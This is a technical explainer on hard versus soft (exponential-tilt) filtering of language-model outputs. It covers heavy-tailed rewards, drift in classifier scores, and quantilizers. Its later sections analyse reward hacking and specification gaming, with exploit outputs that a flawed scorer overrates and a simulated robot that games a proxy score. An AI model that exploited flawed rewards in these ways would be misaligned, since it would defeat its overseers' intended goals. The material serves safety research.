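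The soft filter therefore always has the larger variance at equal average score. The proof uses the product (s − t)(s − s*), which is negative between t and s*, where the hard filter has more probability, and positive outside that range, where the soft filter has more. Its average is therefore higher under the soft filter. The product expands to s² − (t + s*)s + ts*, and the last two terms have the same average under both filters, so the average of s² is higher under the soft filter. Since the means are equal, the variance is higher too. For the five replies, the hard filter at t = 2 has a variance of 0.12, and the tilt with the same mean has a variance of 0.60.

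### When filtering reduces the variance

Comparing the filters does not show whether either has a smaller variance than the base. The standard condition for the hard filter to reduce the variance is that the base density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm never curves upwards. The logarithm is a downward-opening parabola for the normal distribution, a sloping straight line for the exponential and a flat line for the uniform, so all three meet the condition. The Pareto distribution does not, because the logarithm of its density is a constant minus 4 log s, which curves upwards.

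If the density is log-concave, restricting the scores to a smaller interval never increases the variance. Chen (2011), in *A Partial Order on Uncertainty and Information*, credits Mailhot with the stronger result, from 1987, that the distance between any two percentiles does not increase either. For normal scores, the hard filter reduces the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles from 2.56 points to 0.99. For exponential scores, which are the limiting case, the hard filter changes neither the variance nor any of these distances.

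Chen also states the variance result under the weaker condition that the cumulative distribution (the share of scores below each level) is log-concave. This version is false for a filter that removes low scores. The Pareto base meets the condition, but the hard filter raises its variance from 0.75 to 3.48.

Log-concavity also means that the passing outputs' average distance above the threshold never grows as the threshold rises, as the teaching notes *Log-concave functions and transformations thereof* (Zou, 2025) show. For normal scores, this distance is 0.80 at a threshold of 0 and 0.47 at 1.28. For exponential scores, it is always 1. For the Pareto base, it is half the threshold, so it keeps growing.

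Even with bounded scores, a hard filter can increase the variance if the base is not log-concave. Lin gives a counterexample with three possible values, and a similar one works for a filter that removes low scores. Suppose 98 per cent of outputs score 0, 1 per cent score 1 and 1 per cent score 10. The variance is about 1. A hard filter at t = 1 removes the 0s and leaves equal numbers of 1s and 10s, which raises the variance to 20.25. A model could have scores like these if it usually fails a task but occasionally does it passably or very well.

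If the scores have a maximum, a hard filter's threshold limits their variance. The variance of any quantity between a and b is at most ((b − a)/2)². This is Popoviciu's inequality, and *A closed-form expression for the variance of truncated distribution and its uses* gives a short proof of it. After a hard filter at 0.9, scores with a maximum of 1 have a variance of at most 0.0025, whatever the base. The soft filter keeps the full range from 0 to 1, so the inequality only limits the variance to 0.25.

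A soft filter can raise the variance of a score between 0 and 1 to its upper limit. Suppose a verifier gives 1 to correct answers and 0 to the rest, and only 1 per cent of the base model's answers are correct. The variance is then 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. A tilt with λ = 4.6 makes half of the answers correct and raises the variance to 0.25. A stronger tilt reduces it again.

The soft filter can increase the variance even when the base density is log-concave, as the exponential case shows. Zou proves that the product of two log-concave functions is log-concave. Since exp(λs) is log-concave, tilting a log-concave base gives another log-concave density. The tilted density therefore has a single peak, but that peak can be much wider than the base's.

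A stronger condition does limit the variance. If the log density curves downwards everywhere at least as sharply as that of a normal distribution with variance σ², the variance is at most σ². This follows from the Brascamp–Lieb inequality, which Lin lists among the useful facts about log-concavity. A tilt adds the straight line λs to the log density, which leaves its curvature unchanged, so the same limit applies at every λ. The exponential's log density has no curvature, so the inequality sets no limit on its variance.

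### Why heavy-tailed scores have no tilt

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), a paper about errors in RLHF rewards, defines a heavy-tailed distribution as one whose tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. That is, for every positive c, the share of scores above u, multiplied by exp(cu), goes to infinity as u grows.

If the scores are heavy-tailed, no tilt exists for any positive λ, because Z(λ) is infinite. Each output that scores above u has a weight of at least exp(λu), so Z(λ) is at least exp(λu) times the share of outputs above u. This lower bound grows without limit as u rises. With the Pareto base and λ = 0.01, the density multiplied by exp(λs) falls until a score of 400 and then keeps rising.

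Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, consider scores whose chance of exceeding u shrinks roughly like exp(−(u/K)^θ), where K sets the units. At θ = 2, the tail is like a normal distribution's and a tilt exists for every λ. At θ = 1, the tail is like an exponential distribution's and a tilt exists only up to some λ. When θ is below 1, no tilt exists for any positive λ. The Pareto tail is heavier than any of these.

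Ordinary classifier scores can fall on the boundary at θ = 1. Suppose a classifier's probability of acceptability, p, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the base distribution, and the score s is its logit. Then exp(λs) equals (p/(1 − p))^λ, which has a finite average only when λ is below 1, so the tilt exists only at those strengths. If the score is p instead, the tilt exists at every strength, because p cannot exceed 1.

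When no tilt exists, there is also no smallest change that reaches a given average score. Kwa and colleagues prove that, from a heavy-tailed base, some distribution reaches any average one likes with a KL divergence as close to zero as one likes. The method is to give a small extra probability to enormous scores. With the Pareto base, the hard filter reaches a mean of 3.23 at a cost of 2.30 nats. Here is what it costs to reach the same mean by making scores above u more common and scaling everything else down slightly:

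| Level u | Base share above u | New share above u | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.12% | 0.015 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 0.00012% | 0.00003 |

With a heavy-tailed base, each higher level requires less KL divergence, so no level minimizes it. Nearly all of the outputs are unchanged, and a few extreme scores raise the average. This is impossible with a light-tailed base, for which Kwa and colleagues also prove that a limit on KL divergence limits the average score, and that the average returns to the base's as the divergence goes to zero.

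Real scores are never strictly heavy-tailed, because a model with a limited text length can produce only finitely many texts. Kwa and colleagues therefore asked whether a heavy-tailed distribution describes the scores well over the range they take. They used an open reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were approximately normal. A smaller reward model gave approximately normal scores to random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for 30,000 random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

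Samples of this size show little about the far tail. On normal scores, a tilt with λ = 5 draws mostly from scores around 5, and only about one base output in 3.5 million scores higher than that. The researchers therefore ran an optimiser to search for texts with very high rewards, but the texts it found scored too low to matter. If 1 per cent of replies were replaced with the best of these texts, the model would change by 13.35 nats and the average reward would rise by less than 0.03. This is evidence against a heavy tail in one reward model, although a better search might have found higher scores.

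In practice, people often apply the tilt to a finite sample of outputs, where Z is always finite. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) gives each of 8,192 responses per prompt the same base probability, then computes the tilted average reward and KL divergence exactly for that pool. Heavy tails are still a problem in a finite pool, though the finite Z hides it. Suppose the scores in a pool of 8,192 follow the Pareto distribution closely, so that the highest is about 20.2 and the next about 16. A tilt with λ = 1 gives the top output 98 per cent of the probability, so a pool with a different top output would give a very different result. In a similar pool of normal scores, the top output gets only 0.3 per cent.

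Transforming the score can make the tilt exist again. The logarithm of a Pareto score with index 3 has an exponential distribution with rate 3, so a tilt on the logarithm exists for every λ below 3. Percentile scores are uniform, so their tilt exists for every λ. Capping the score also works, and Kwa and colleagues recommend bounded or light-tailed rewards for this reason.

"Heavy-tailed" has a different meaning for bounded scores. In *Best-of-Tails*, where rewards cannot exceed 1, a heavy tail means that many responses score close to 1, and a light tail means that very few do. A tilt exists in both cases.

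Another solution, used by Zhang and colleagues, is to measure change with Rényi divergence instead of KL divergence, because it penalises large density ratios more. Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average density ratio, whereas KL divergence is the average of the logarithm. In the Pareto example with u = 1,000, scores above 1,000 become more than a million times as likely. The KL divergence is only 0.015 nats, because so few outputs are involved, but the Rényi divergence is 7.2 nats. For the hard filter, both divergences are 2.30 nats, since all the outputs it keeps have the same density ratio. For tails with θ below 1, Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the average reward finite, which a limit on KL divergence does not.

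## What happens when the threshold or the scores shift slightly

A filter can change slightly in three ways: the setting (the threshold t or the tilt strength λ) changes, all the scores shift together, as when a new version of a classifier is stricter about everything, or individual scores shift, each by its own error. The hard filter's sensitivity to these changes depends on how many outputs score close to t. When many do, a change in the third decimal place can remove half of the accepted outputs. The soft filter has no threshold where this can happen, but it is very sensitive when λ is large or the filtered scores are widely spread.

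### Moving the threshold or the tilt strength

Let f be any numerical property of an output, such as its score, its length, or a 1 if it mentions politics and a 0 if it doesn't. Its average after the hard filter is

The mean of f over samples that score at least t is E[f | s ≥ t] = N(t) / α(t), where N(t) = ∫ₜ^∞ p(s) E[f | s] ds and α(t) is the probability that a sample scores at least t.

Raising t removes the outputs that score exactly t, so α falls at the rate p(t) and N falls at the rate p(t) · E[f | s = t]. The quotient rule then gives

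d/dt E[f | s ≥ t] = h(t) · (E[f | s ≥ t] − E[f | s = t]).

The hazard rate h(t) is the fraction of accepted outputs that the filter loses per point of increase in t. The bracket is the difference between the average accepted output and the outputs the filter loses.

After the soft filter, the average of f is the sum of P(x) · f(x) · exp(λs(x)), divided by Z(λ). Differentiating the sum brings down a factor of s, and Z′/Z is the average score, so

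d/dλ E_λ[f] = E_λ[f · s] − E_λ[f] · E_λ[s] = Cov_λ(f, s).

This covariance is positive when f tends to be higher for outputs with higher scores. If f is the score itself, the covariance is the variance of the score.

The hard filter's formula depends heavily on the outputs at the threshold, which may be unusual. Suppose a hard filter keeps the top 10 per cent of standard normal scores, so that h = 1.755, and that 10 per cent of the accepted outputs mention politics but 30 per cent of those right at the threshold do. The share of accepted outputs that mention politics then changes at a rate of 1.755 × (0.10 − 0.30) = −0.35 per point. Raising t by 0.1 lowers that share from 10 per cent to about 6.5 per cent, although nobody designed the filter to do that. Under the soft filter, the outputs at any one score make up only a small part of the covariance.

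In the same example, the hard filter's mean score rises with the threshold at a rate of 1.755 × (1.755 − 1.282) = 0.83. The tilt with the same mean has λ = 1.755, and its mean score rises with λ at a rate of 1 because its variance is 1. The table shows the effect of raising each setting slightly.

| Increase | Filter | Rise in mean | Probability that moves | KL divergence of new from old (nats) |
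|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Hard | 0.084 | 16% | 0.180 |
| 0.1 | Soft | 0.100 | 4.0% | 0.005 |
| 0.05 | Hard | 0.042 | 8.5% | 0.089 |
| 0.05 | Soft | 0.050 | 2.0% | 0.00125 |
| 0.01 | Hard | 0.008 | 1.7% | 0.018 |
| 0.01 | Soft | 0.010 | 0.4% | 0.00005 |

The mean score is about equally sensitive under both filters, but the hard filter replaces four times as much of the distribution. It replaces outputs that score about 1.33 with outputs that average 1.84, a gain of only 0.51 each. The soft filter mostly moves probability from well below its mean to well above it, for an average gain of 2.5, so it changes the mean by a similar amount while moving much less probability.

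This advantage depends on the base distribution. For exponential scores, the tilt that matches a top-10-per-cent filter has λ = 0.697 and a variance of 10.9. Raising λ by 0.1 increases the mean from 3.30 to 4.93 and moves 15 per cent of the probability. Raising the hard filter's threshold by 0.1 increases the mean by 0.1 and moves 9.5 per cent. Small changes to λ have large effects here because λ is close to 1, where the tilted distribution stops existing.

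### How the KL divergence grows

When the threshold rises from t to t + δ, the probability of every output that still passes is multiplied by α(t)/α(t + δ). The KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is the logarithm of that factor, which is about h(t) · δ for small δ. Halving a small shift therefore roughly halves the divergence, as the table shows.

The divergence in the other direction is infinite, because the old filter allows some outputs that the new one rejects. *The duo Bregman and Fenchel-Young divergences* (2022) derives both results for densities cut off in this way. *A note on the quasiconvex Jensen divergences and the quasiconvex Bregman divergences* (2019) constructs families of nested densities with the same asymmetry.

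For the soft filter, substituting the definition of the tilt gives

D(P_λ||P_(λ+δ)) = log Z(λ + δ) − log Z(λ) − δ · E_λ[s].

Since E_λ[s] is the slope of log Z at λ, the KL divergence is the gap between the curve log Z and its tangent line at λ. *On Rényi and Tsallis entropies and divergences for exponential families* (2011) proves the general version, in which the gap is called a Bregman divergence. For small δ, the KL divergence is about half the variance of the score times δ². It is finite in both directions, and the two values nearly agree when δ is small. *Statistical exponential families* (2009) describes the same relation through the Fisher metric, which for a tilt is the variance of the score.

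These figures can be converted into the number of outputs someone would need to see to tell the old setting from the new one. Suppose they want a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1, or about 3 nats of evidence. If λ has changed by 0.1, each output supplies 0.005 nats on average, so they need about 600 outputs. If the threshold has risen by 0.1, each output supplies 0.18 nats, so they need about 17. If the threshold has not risen, about one output in six scores between the two thresholds, and a single such output rules out the higher one.

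### Crowded scores, ties and strict thresholds

The hazard rate can be far higher than 1.755. Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that each of 10,000 outputs is acceptable. Of these, 6,000 score below 0.990, 2,000 are spread evenly between 0.990 and 0.992, and 2,000 score above 0.992. Raising the threshold from 0.990 to 0.992 halves the number of accepted outputs, from 4,000 to 2,000. The density at 0.990 is 0.2/0.002 = 100 and the acceptance rate is 0.4, so the hazard rate is 100/0.4 = 250.

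Whether 0.002 is a small shift depends on the scale. In logits the two thresholds are 4.60 and 4.82, and the hazard rate at the lower one is about 2.5, not much higher than in the normal example. Converting the scores to logits doesn't change which outputs pass, so it offers no protection if the classifier's probabilities really do vary by 0.002 from one version to the next. The useful comparison is between the width of the crowded region and the usual size of the errors. (Crowding can also be deliberate, if a generator learns to produce outputs that only just pass.)

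A small change in the threshold has the largest effect when several replies have the same score. For the five replies A to E, any threshold above 1 and up to 2 keeps C, D and E. Raising it from 2 to 2.01 removes C and D, which both score 2, and the acceptance rate drops from 0.35 to 0.05. This moves 86 per cent of the filtered probability from C and D to E, and the KL divergence of the new filtered distribution from the old one is log 7 = 1.95 nats. By contrast, raising λ from 1 to 1.01 increases the tilt's mean score by less than 0.01.

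The same problem arises in pricing. Smith (2023), in *Selection Problems, the Exponential Mechanism, and Report Noisy Max*, imagines selling a song to people who would all pay at most $0.70. A price of $0.69 earns nearly as much as $0.70, but at $0.71 nobody buys. McSherry and Talwar (2007), in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, identify this kind of drop from the best possible revenue to none as a difficulty their method has to handle.

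Integer scores produce many ties. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had twenty language models review papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, using the conference's scale from 1 to 4. In 473 of 475 reviews the rating was a 2 or a 3. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, two OpenAI models, rated 23 of 24 papers a 2, so a threshold of 2 accepts nearly all the papers, a threshold of 3 accepts at most one, and no threshold accepts a number in between.

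The models could make finer distinctions than their ratings showed. Guo also asked each model to estimate each paper's percentile among all submissions, and compared the answers with the previous year's conference decisions. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper scores above a randomly chosen rejected one, so guessing gives 0.5. The two models' ratings had AUCs of 0.49 and 0.51, and their percentiles had AUCs of 0.66 and 0.72. Asking for a finer score is therefore a better fix than looking for the right integer cutoff.

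When only a coarse score is available, the filter can break ties at random. Always keeping E and keeping C and D half of the time gives an acceptance rate of 0.20, and changing that fraction can give any rate between 0.05 and 0.35. The drawback is that outputs with the same score are treated differently.

Even without crowding or ties, a strict threshold is more fragile than a lenient one if the scores are normal:

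| Acceptance rate | Threshold | Hazard rate | Accepted outputs lost when t rises by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.80 | 8% |
| 10% | 1.28 | 1.76 | 16% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.67 | 24% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 3.37 | 29% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75 | 4.95 | 39% |

Strict thresholds are also harder to set accurately. Someone who wants to accept one output in 1,000 and has a sample of 10,000 must set the threshold using only about ten outputs. The number above the intended threshold varies by about three by chance, which causes an error of roughly 0.1 in t. According to the table, that error changes the accepted set by more than a quarter.

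For any log-concave density, the hazard rate never falls as the threshold t rises. For the exponential base, it is always 1. For uniform scores, it is 1/(1 − t), which reaches 100 at t = 0.99, and moving the threshold from 0.99 to 0.995 halves the accepted set. The Pareto base with index 3 has a heavy tail, which rules out a soft filter but makes a strict hard filter unusually stable. Its hazard rate is 3/t, which falls as t rises. At the one-in-a-million threshold, t = 100, raising t by 0.1 removes only 0.3 per cent of the accepted outputs.

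### When every score changes together

Adding the same constant c to every score leaves the tilt unchanged, but for the hard filter it is equivalent to lowering a fixed threshold by c. Multiplying every score by a constant affects both filters. The table shows the effects of some changes of this kind on the normal example, with t fixed at 1.28 and λ at 1.755.

| Change to every score | Acceptance rate, fixed threshold | Acceptance rate, percentile threshold | Tilt's mean, in original points |
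|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% | 1.755 |
| Add 0.1 | 11.9% | 10% | 1.755 |
| Add 0.5 | 21.7% | 10% | 1.755 |
| Multiply by 1.1 | 12.2% | 10% | 1.93 |

Filtering at a percentile threshold and tilting by percentile both give the same result after any change that preserves the order of the scores, even one that stretches part of the scale and squeezes another.

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the tilt unchanged, and the constant can differ between prompts because each prompt has its own Z. *Threshold-Guided Optimization for Visual Generative Models* (Bai, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes the tilt as having its own threshold, β log Z, where β = 1/λ. Outputs that score above this threshold become more likely, and those below it become less likely. For the five replies at λ = 1, the threshold is 1.46, so C, D and E become more likely and A and B become less likely.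 If every score rises by 10, the threshold rises to 11.46 and the same three replies become more likely.

Nobody can compute that level for a real model, so Bai and colleagues train image and video generators with one threshold for all prompts, typically the median score. This is practical, but it doesn't protect against differences between prompts. If the scorer rates one prompt's outputs too highly, all of them can exceed the median and count as good. Their training loss also gives each example a weight of 1 + c|s − t|, where c is a constant they choose. Examples at the threshold, whose labels a tiny error could reverse, therefore get the smallest weight, which is 1.

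A percentile threshold works poorly when the generator improves. If a better generator raises the share of outputs above the old threshold from 10 to 40 per cent, a fixed threshold accepts the full 40 per cent, while a percentile threshold still accepts only 10 per cent and rejects three-quarters of the outputs that meet the old standard. The percentile threshold is therefore the better choice when the classifier has changed, and the fixed threshold when the outputs have. One can't tell from the new scores alone which has changed, so one needs a set of old outputs to score again.

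### When individual scores are wrong

Suppose each score may be wrong by up to ε in either direction. Each weight exp(λs) then changes by a factor between exp(−λε) and exp(λε). Z is an average of these weights over the base, so it changes by a factor in the same range. In the worst case, the weight rises and Z falls, each by a factor of exp(λε), so an output's density ratio changes by a factor of at most exp(2λε).

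With λ = 1.755 and ε = 0.1, this factor is 1.42, so no output becomes more than 42 per cent more likely or more than 30 per cent less likely, whatever the pattern of errors. The share of probability that moves between outputs is at most tanh(λε/2), which is 9 per cent here.

The limit depends only on the range of the errors. If they all lie between a and b, the limit is exp(λ(b − a)). If every output has the same error, the range is zero, which is again the case of adding a constant to every score.

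The bound comes from the exponential mechanism, which McSherry and Talwar introduced to protect privacy. The mechanism picks an item at random by tilting a base distribution with scores computed from personal data. If one person's data can change any score by at most Δ, it can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most exp(2λΔ), so an observer learns little about that person from the result. Smith proves the bound with one factor of exp(λΔ) for the change in the weight and another for the change in the normalising constant. He also notes that the second factor is unnecessary for mechanisms whose normalising constant doesn't depend on the data.

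In his example, people vote to name a mascot and can approve as many of 100 names as they like. One voter can change each name's score by at most 1. With λ = 0.25, no voter can change any name's chance of winning by a factor of more than exp(0.5), or about 1.65. But a λ this small favours popular names only weakly. The chosen name is guaranteed to be within about 37 votes of the most popular one 99 per cent of the time, but no closer.

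A hard filter has no such bound. If the classifier scores C at 1.99 instead of 2, C's probability drops from 0.571 to zero under the hard filter at t = 2, but only from 0.344 to 0.341 under the tilt with λ = 1. In the normal example, errors of up to 0.1 can move as much as 18 per cent of the hard filter's probability, about twice the tilt's limit. In the crowded example, errors of 0.002 can remove half the accepted outputs, and when every accepted output scores exactly t, downward errors of any size can remove them all.

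The hard filter is fragile to errors near the threshold, but it handles errors in the few highest scores better than a tilt does, especially a strong one. If the classifier gives E a score of 2.5 instead of 3, E still passes the hard filter and nothing changes. The same error lowers E's probability from 23 to 16 per cent under the tilt with λ = 1, and from 76 to 42 per cent with λ = 3. The bound exp(2λε) is also of little use when λ is large. With λ = 20 and errors of 0.1, it is 55.

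A filter can also blur the cutoff by keeping each output with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(s − t)/T)), where the temperature T sets the width of the blur. This sigmoid is close to 1 far above t and close to exp((s − t)/T) far below it, which is a tilt with λ = 1/T. The blurred filter therefore treats high-scoring outputs almost equally, as a hard filter does, and keeps fewer low-scoring outputs as the score falls, as a soft filter does. Moving t by δ changes any output's density ratio by a factor of at most exp(δ/T). In the crowded example with T = 0.01, a shift of 0.002 changes each ratio by at most 22 per cent, whereas the same shift in a hard filter removes half the outputs. As T goes to zero, the blurred filter approaches the hard filter and the bound grows without limit.

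Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, use such a curve to train a better scorer. They filter false claims out of a language model's reasoning, with a threshold chosen on test data to guarantee a given reliability. With hand-made scores, guarantees above 90 per cent can require removing up to 60 per cent of the true claims as well. A scorer is hard to train with a hard cutoff, because a small change in a score usually has no effect and occasionally has a sudden one. They therefore trained with the blurred cutoff and used the hard one for the final filter. The trained scorer kept up to 141 per cent more true claims on a set of mathematics problems. A better scorer therefore loses fewer true claims at a strict threshold, but a small change in a score near the threshold can still determine whether the final filter keeps a claim.

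### Scores that drifted after an update

The best-documented case of drift is Perspective API, a free toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Its scores run from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more toxic text, so a filter keeps the low scores. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, took about 99,000 prompts with published scores from 2020 or earlier and scored the same texts again in February 2023. The average score had fallen from 0.29 to 0.19. The number of prompts above the usual cutoff of 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, or by 46 per cent. (The paper's text says 49 per cent, which does not match its own counts.)

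This mattered more to someone collecting toxic prompts as test material, who lost nearly half of them, than to someone keeping the non-toxic ones. The non-toxic set would have grown from 77,272 to 87,475 prompts, so about 12 per cent of the larger set would have been new.

Rescoring reduced the number of sentences above the stricter cutoff by a larger proportion, as the hazard rates for light tails suggest it would. The set of full sentences was selected so that 25,000 fell into each quarter of the scale. After rescoring, about half as many sentences as before scored above 0.5, but only about a fifth as many above 0.75.

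A percentile cutoff would have corrected for much of this drift, but not all of it. Most of the prompts that crossed the threshold went from toxic to non-toxic, but 232 went the other way. If the update had preserved the order of the scores, all of these prompts would have crossed in the same direction.

Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the outputs of 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, which changed the rank of 24. For OpenAI's text-curie-001, the share fell from 10.7 to 9.0 per cent, and the model rose from 35th place to 23rd. Many models had almost the same toxicity, so a small change could alter their ranks, just as a small shift in a threshold can reclassify many outputs when their scores lie close to it.

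Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, report that Jigsaw retrained the classifier without publishing a log of changes or letting users stay on a fixed version. They found 241 papers that used or studied it, including 29 that used it to filter training data, and criticise the common practice of setting the score threshold separately for each study. Researchers can repeat the rescoring only until 31 December 2026, the service's last day according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

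Guo's paper reviews show a larger shift between versions of newer models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a rating of 3 or 4 to 62 per cent of 183 randomly chosen submissions, while Claude Opus 5.5, released seven months later, gave one to 10 per cent. Switching to the later version moved 95 papers from a rating of 3 or 4 to a lower one, and none in the other direction. Running the same version twice on a smaller set moved only one paper between those two groups.

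Part of the change was in the threshold, since Opus 4.6 gave a 3 to any paper it placed above about the 42nd percentile, while later versions set the threshold between the 52nd and the 58th. Opus 5.5 also placed papers lower when Guo asked only for a percentile and a chance of acceptance, so part of the change was in the scores. For Google's Gemini models, the threshold rose only from the 60th percentile to the 62nd, but the median paper fell from the 75th percentile to about the 57th. These percentiles are the models' own estimates, so they can drift like any other score.

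Telling the models what share to accept did not help. When told to give about the top 30 per cent of papers a 3 or 4, Opus 4.6 accepted 92 per cent and Opus 5.5 accepted 12 per cent. Ranking the papers by each version's percentile estimates and accepting the top 30 per cent worked much better. The two versions then agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when Guo used their raw ratings.

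Even so, only about 12 of the 17 papers that each version selected were the same. The rankings had changed too, and no choice of threshold can undo that. The percentile cutoffs made the two versions more consistent with each other, but they did not agree measurably better with human reviewers than the raw ratings did.

Guo and Pozzobon and colleagues all recommend checking for drift by rescoring a fixed set of texts, which in Guo's case have human labels. The average score over that set may miss a change. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that a hosted Claude model's behaviour changed even though Anthropic documents that version as fixed. One component of the model's bias halved while a closely related one stayed the same, so a single summary figure could have missed the change. The model's weights were supposedly identical, but it reasoned before answering in 59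 per cent of runs in June and in every run under the later configuration.

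## What happens when the score is a flawed measure of quality

A classifier's score s is only an estimate of an output's true quality V, so s = V + X, where X is the classifier's error. Both filters select on s, so they favour outputs the classifier overrates as well as outputs of high quality. Which filter produces better outputs depends on how V changes with s, especially at very high scores, where the soft filter puts far more probability than the hard filter.

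### How much quality each filter delivers

Neither filter changes the relative probabilities of outputs with equal scores. The average quality of the outputs with a given score is therefore the same before and after filtering. Call this average m(s) = E[V given s]. If Q is the filtered distribution, then for either filter

E_Q[V] = E_Q[m(s)].

Suppose V and X are independent and normal, each with mean 0. Then m is a straight line:

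m(s) = s · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

Suppose the score is the sum of quality and an independent error, both normal with mean zero and variance 0.5. The scores are then standard normal, and the average quality at score s is m(s) = s/2. Keeping the top 10 per cent and tilting with λ = 1.755 both raise the average score to 1.755 and the average quality to 0.88, and the other half of the gain in score is error. Whenever m is a straight line, two filters with the same average score give the same average quality.

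At equal average score, the two filters can differ in average quality only if m is curved. The hard filter has more probability between t and a crossing point s* (1.28 and 2.19 in the normal example), and the soft filter has more outside that range. If m curves downwards, so that each extra point of score adds less quality, the hard filter gives higher average quality. This is because the straight line that meets m at t and s* has the same average under both filters, while m is above the line where the hard filter has more probability and below it where the soft filter has more. If m curves upwards, it is below the line between t and s* and above it outside, so the soft filter gives higher average quality.

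| How quality depends on the score | Average quality, hard filter | Average quality, soft filter |
|---|---|---|
| Equals the score | 1.755 | 1.755 |
| Equals the score up to 2, then stays at 2 | 1.67 | 1.47 |
| Is zero up to 2, then rises by a point per point | 0.08 | 0.29 |

The second row describes a classifier whose highest scores don't indicate higher quality, and the third describes a task where only the very best outputs have any value.

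### An exploit and a disaster

The flaws in the score that matter most in practice may affect very few outputs. Suppose the example with normally distributed scores also contains an exploit, a worthless reply that the classifier gives a score of 6, with a base probability of one in a million. The hard filter multiplies its probability by 10, to 0.001 per cent. The soft filter multiplies it by exp(1.755 × 6 − 1.54), or about 8,000, to 0.8 per cent. In 10,000 filtered outputs, the soft filter would produce about 80 exploits on average, and the hard filter would most likely produce none.

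The soft filter's result also depends heavily on the exploit's exact score:

| Exploit's score | Share after the hard filter | Share after the soft filter |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.001% | 0.8% |
| 7 | 0.001% | 4.4% |
| 8 | 0.001% | 21% |
| 9 | 0.001% | 61% |

Suppose that 1 per cent of base outputs are very bad and that the classifier correctly scores them at −2. The hard filter removes them all. The soft filter reduces them to about 0.006 per cent of outputs, or one in 16,000. That rate may be acceptable for rude replies but not for instructions that could get someone killed.

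The hard filter does better in both cases, but the soft filter does better in others. If a harmful output has a base probability of 0.1 per cent and scores 1.5, just above the threshold, the hard filter raises its share to about 1 per cent and the soft filter only to 0.3 per cent. If the one-in-a-million reply with a score of 6 is a real breakthrough, the soft filter produces it 800 times as often as the hard filter does.

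The soft filter is vulnerable to exploits largely because of the scale of the score. Tilting by percentile with λ = 20 gives the same average percentile as keeping the top 10 per cent. No output can then become more than 20 times as likely, so the probability of the exploit rises only to 0.002 per cent, and that of the disaster falls below one in a billion. However, the breakthrough also becomes only 20 times as likely, because excellent and very good outputs have almost the same percentile.

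### The quantilizer guarantee

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), based a proposal on the hard filter's limit of 1/α on the density ratio. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem with a system whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it crashes the market. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, is the hard filter with a percentile threshold. It ranks actions from a base distribution by how well they serve the stated goal, then picks at random from the top share α of that distribution.

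Let c(x) be any cost that is never negative, including one that nobody thought to measure. After the hard filter, its average is the sum of P(x)c(x)/α over the outputs that pass. Adding the outputs that fail can only increase the sum, so

E[c after the hard filter] ≤ E[c under the base] / α.

At α = 10 per cent, filtering can raise expected harm to at most ten times its original level, whatever the harm is and however it relates to the score.

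The hard filter also has the highest average score of any method with this guarantee. If the costs are unknown, they could all fall on the output whose probability rose by the largest factor, so guaranteeing an expected cost of at most 1/α times the base's requires every density ratio to be at most 1/α. Under that limit, the average score is highest when the best outputs get the full ratio until no probability is left, which is what the hard filter does. For the five replies A to E, the hard filter at t = 2 has a ratio of 2.86 and an average score of 2.14. A tilt whose largest ratio is also 2.86 has λ = 0.61 and an average score of only 1.57.

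*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that the guarantee for filtering depends on the assumption that hidden effects can only be bad. Suppose the 90 per cent of outputs that fail the filter each do 100 points of hidden good, while those that pass each do 900 points of hidden harm. The average hidden effect is zero under the base but −900 after filtering. If hidden benefits have no limit, only the unfiltered base has a guarantee. If hidden harms are limited and hidden benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either the unfiltered base or always choosing the highest-scoring action.

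Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores. In one, the score measured how far a hopping robot leaned forward, but the true aim was to travel and stay upright. To make a quantilizer, he trained a model to imitate the human demonstrations that did best on the flawed score. The robot fell over when the system controlling it was trained to maximise the flawed score, and in all three tasks the quantilizers did better on the true aim than a system trained that way.

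The comparison with imitating all the demonstrations was less favourable. Keeping only the top 1 per cent helped substantially with the robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation at driving a car up a hill and at video pinball. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball, and that guarantee applies to exact filtering, which Carey's models only approximated from a limited number of demonstrations.

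### The debate about a safe base

The guarantee is relative to the base model, so filtering may not make a harmful model safer. If 5 per cent of the base model's outputs are harmful and harm is unrelated to the score, 5 per cent of the kept outputs will be harmful at any threshold. If the harmful outputs all score in the top 10 per cent, keeping only that 10 per cent raises their share to 50 per cent.

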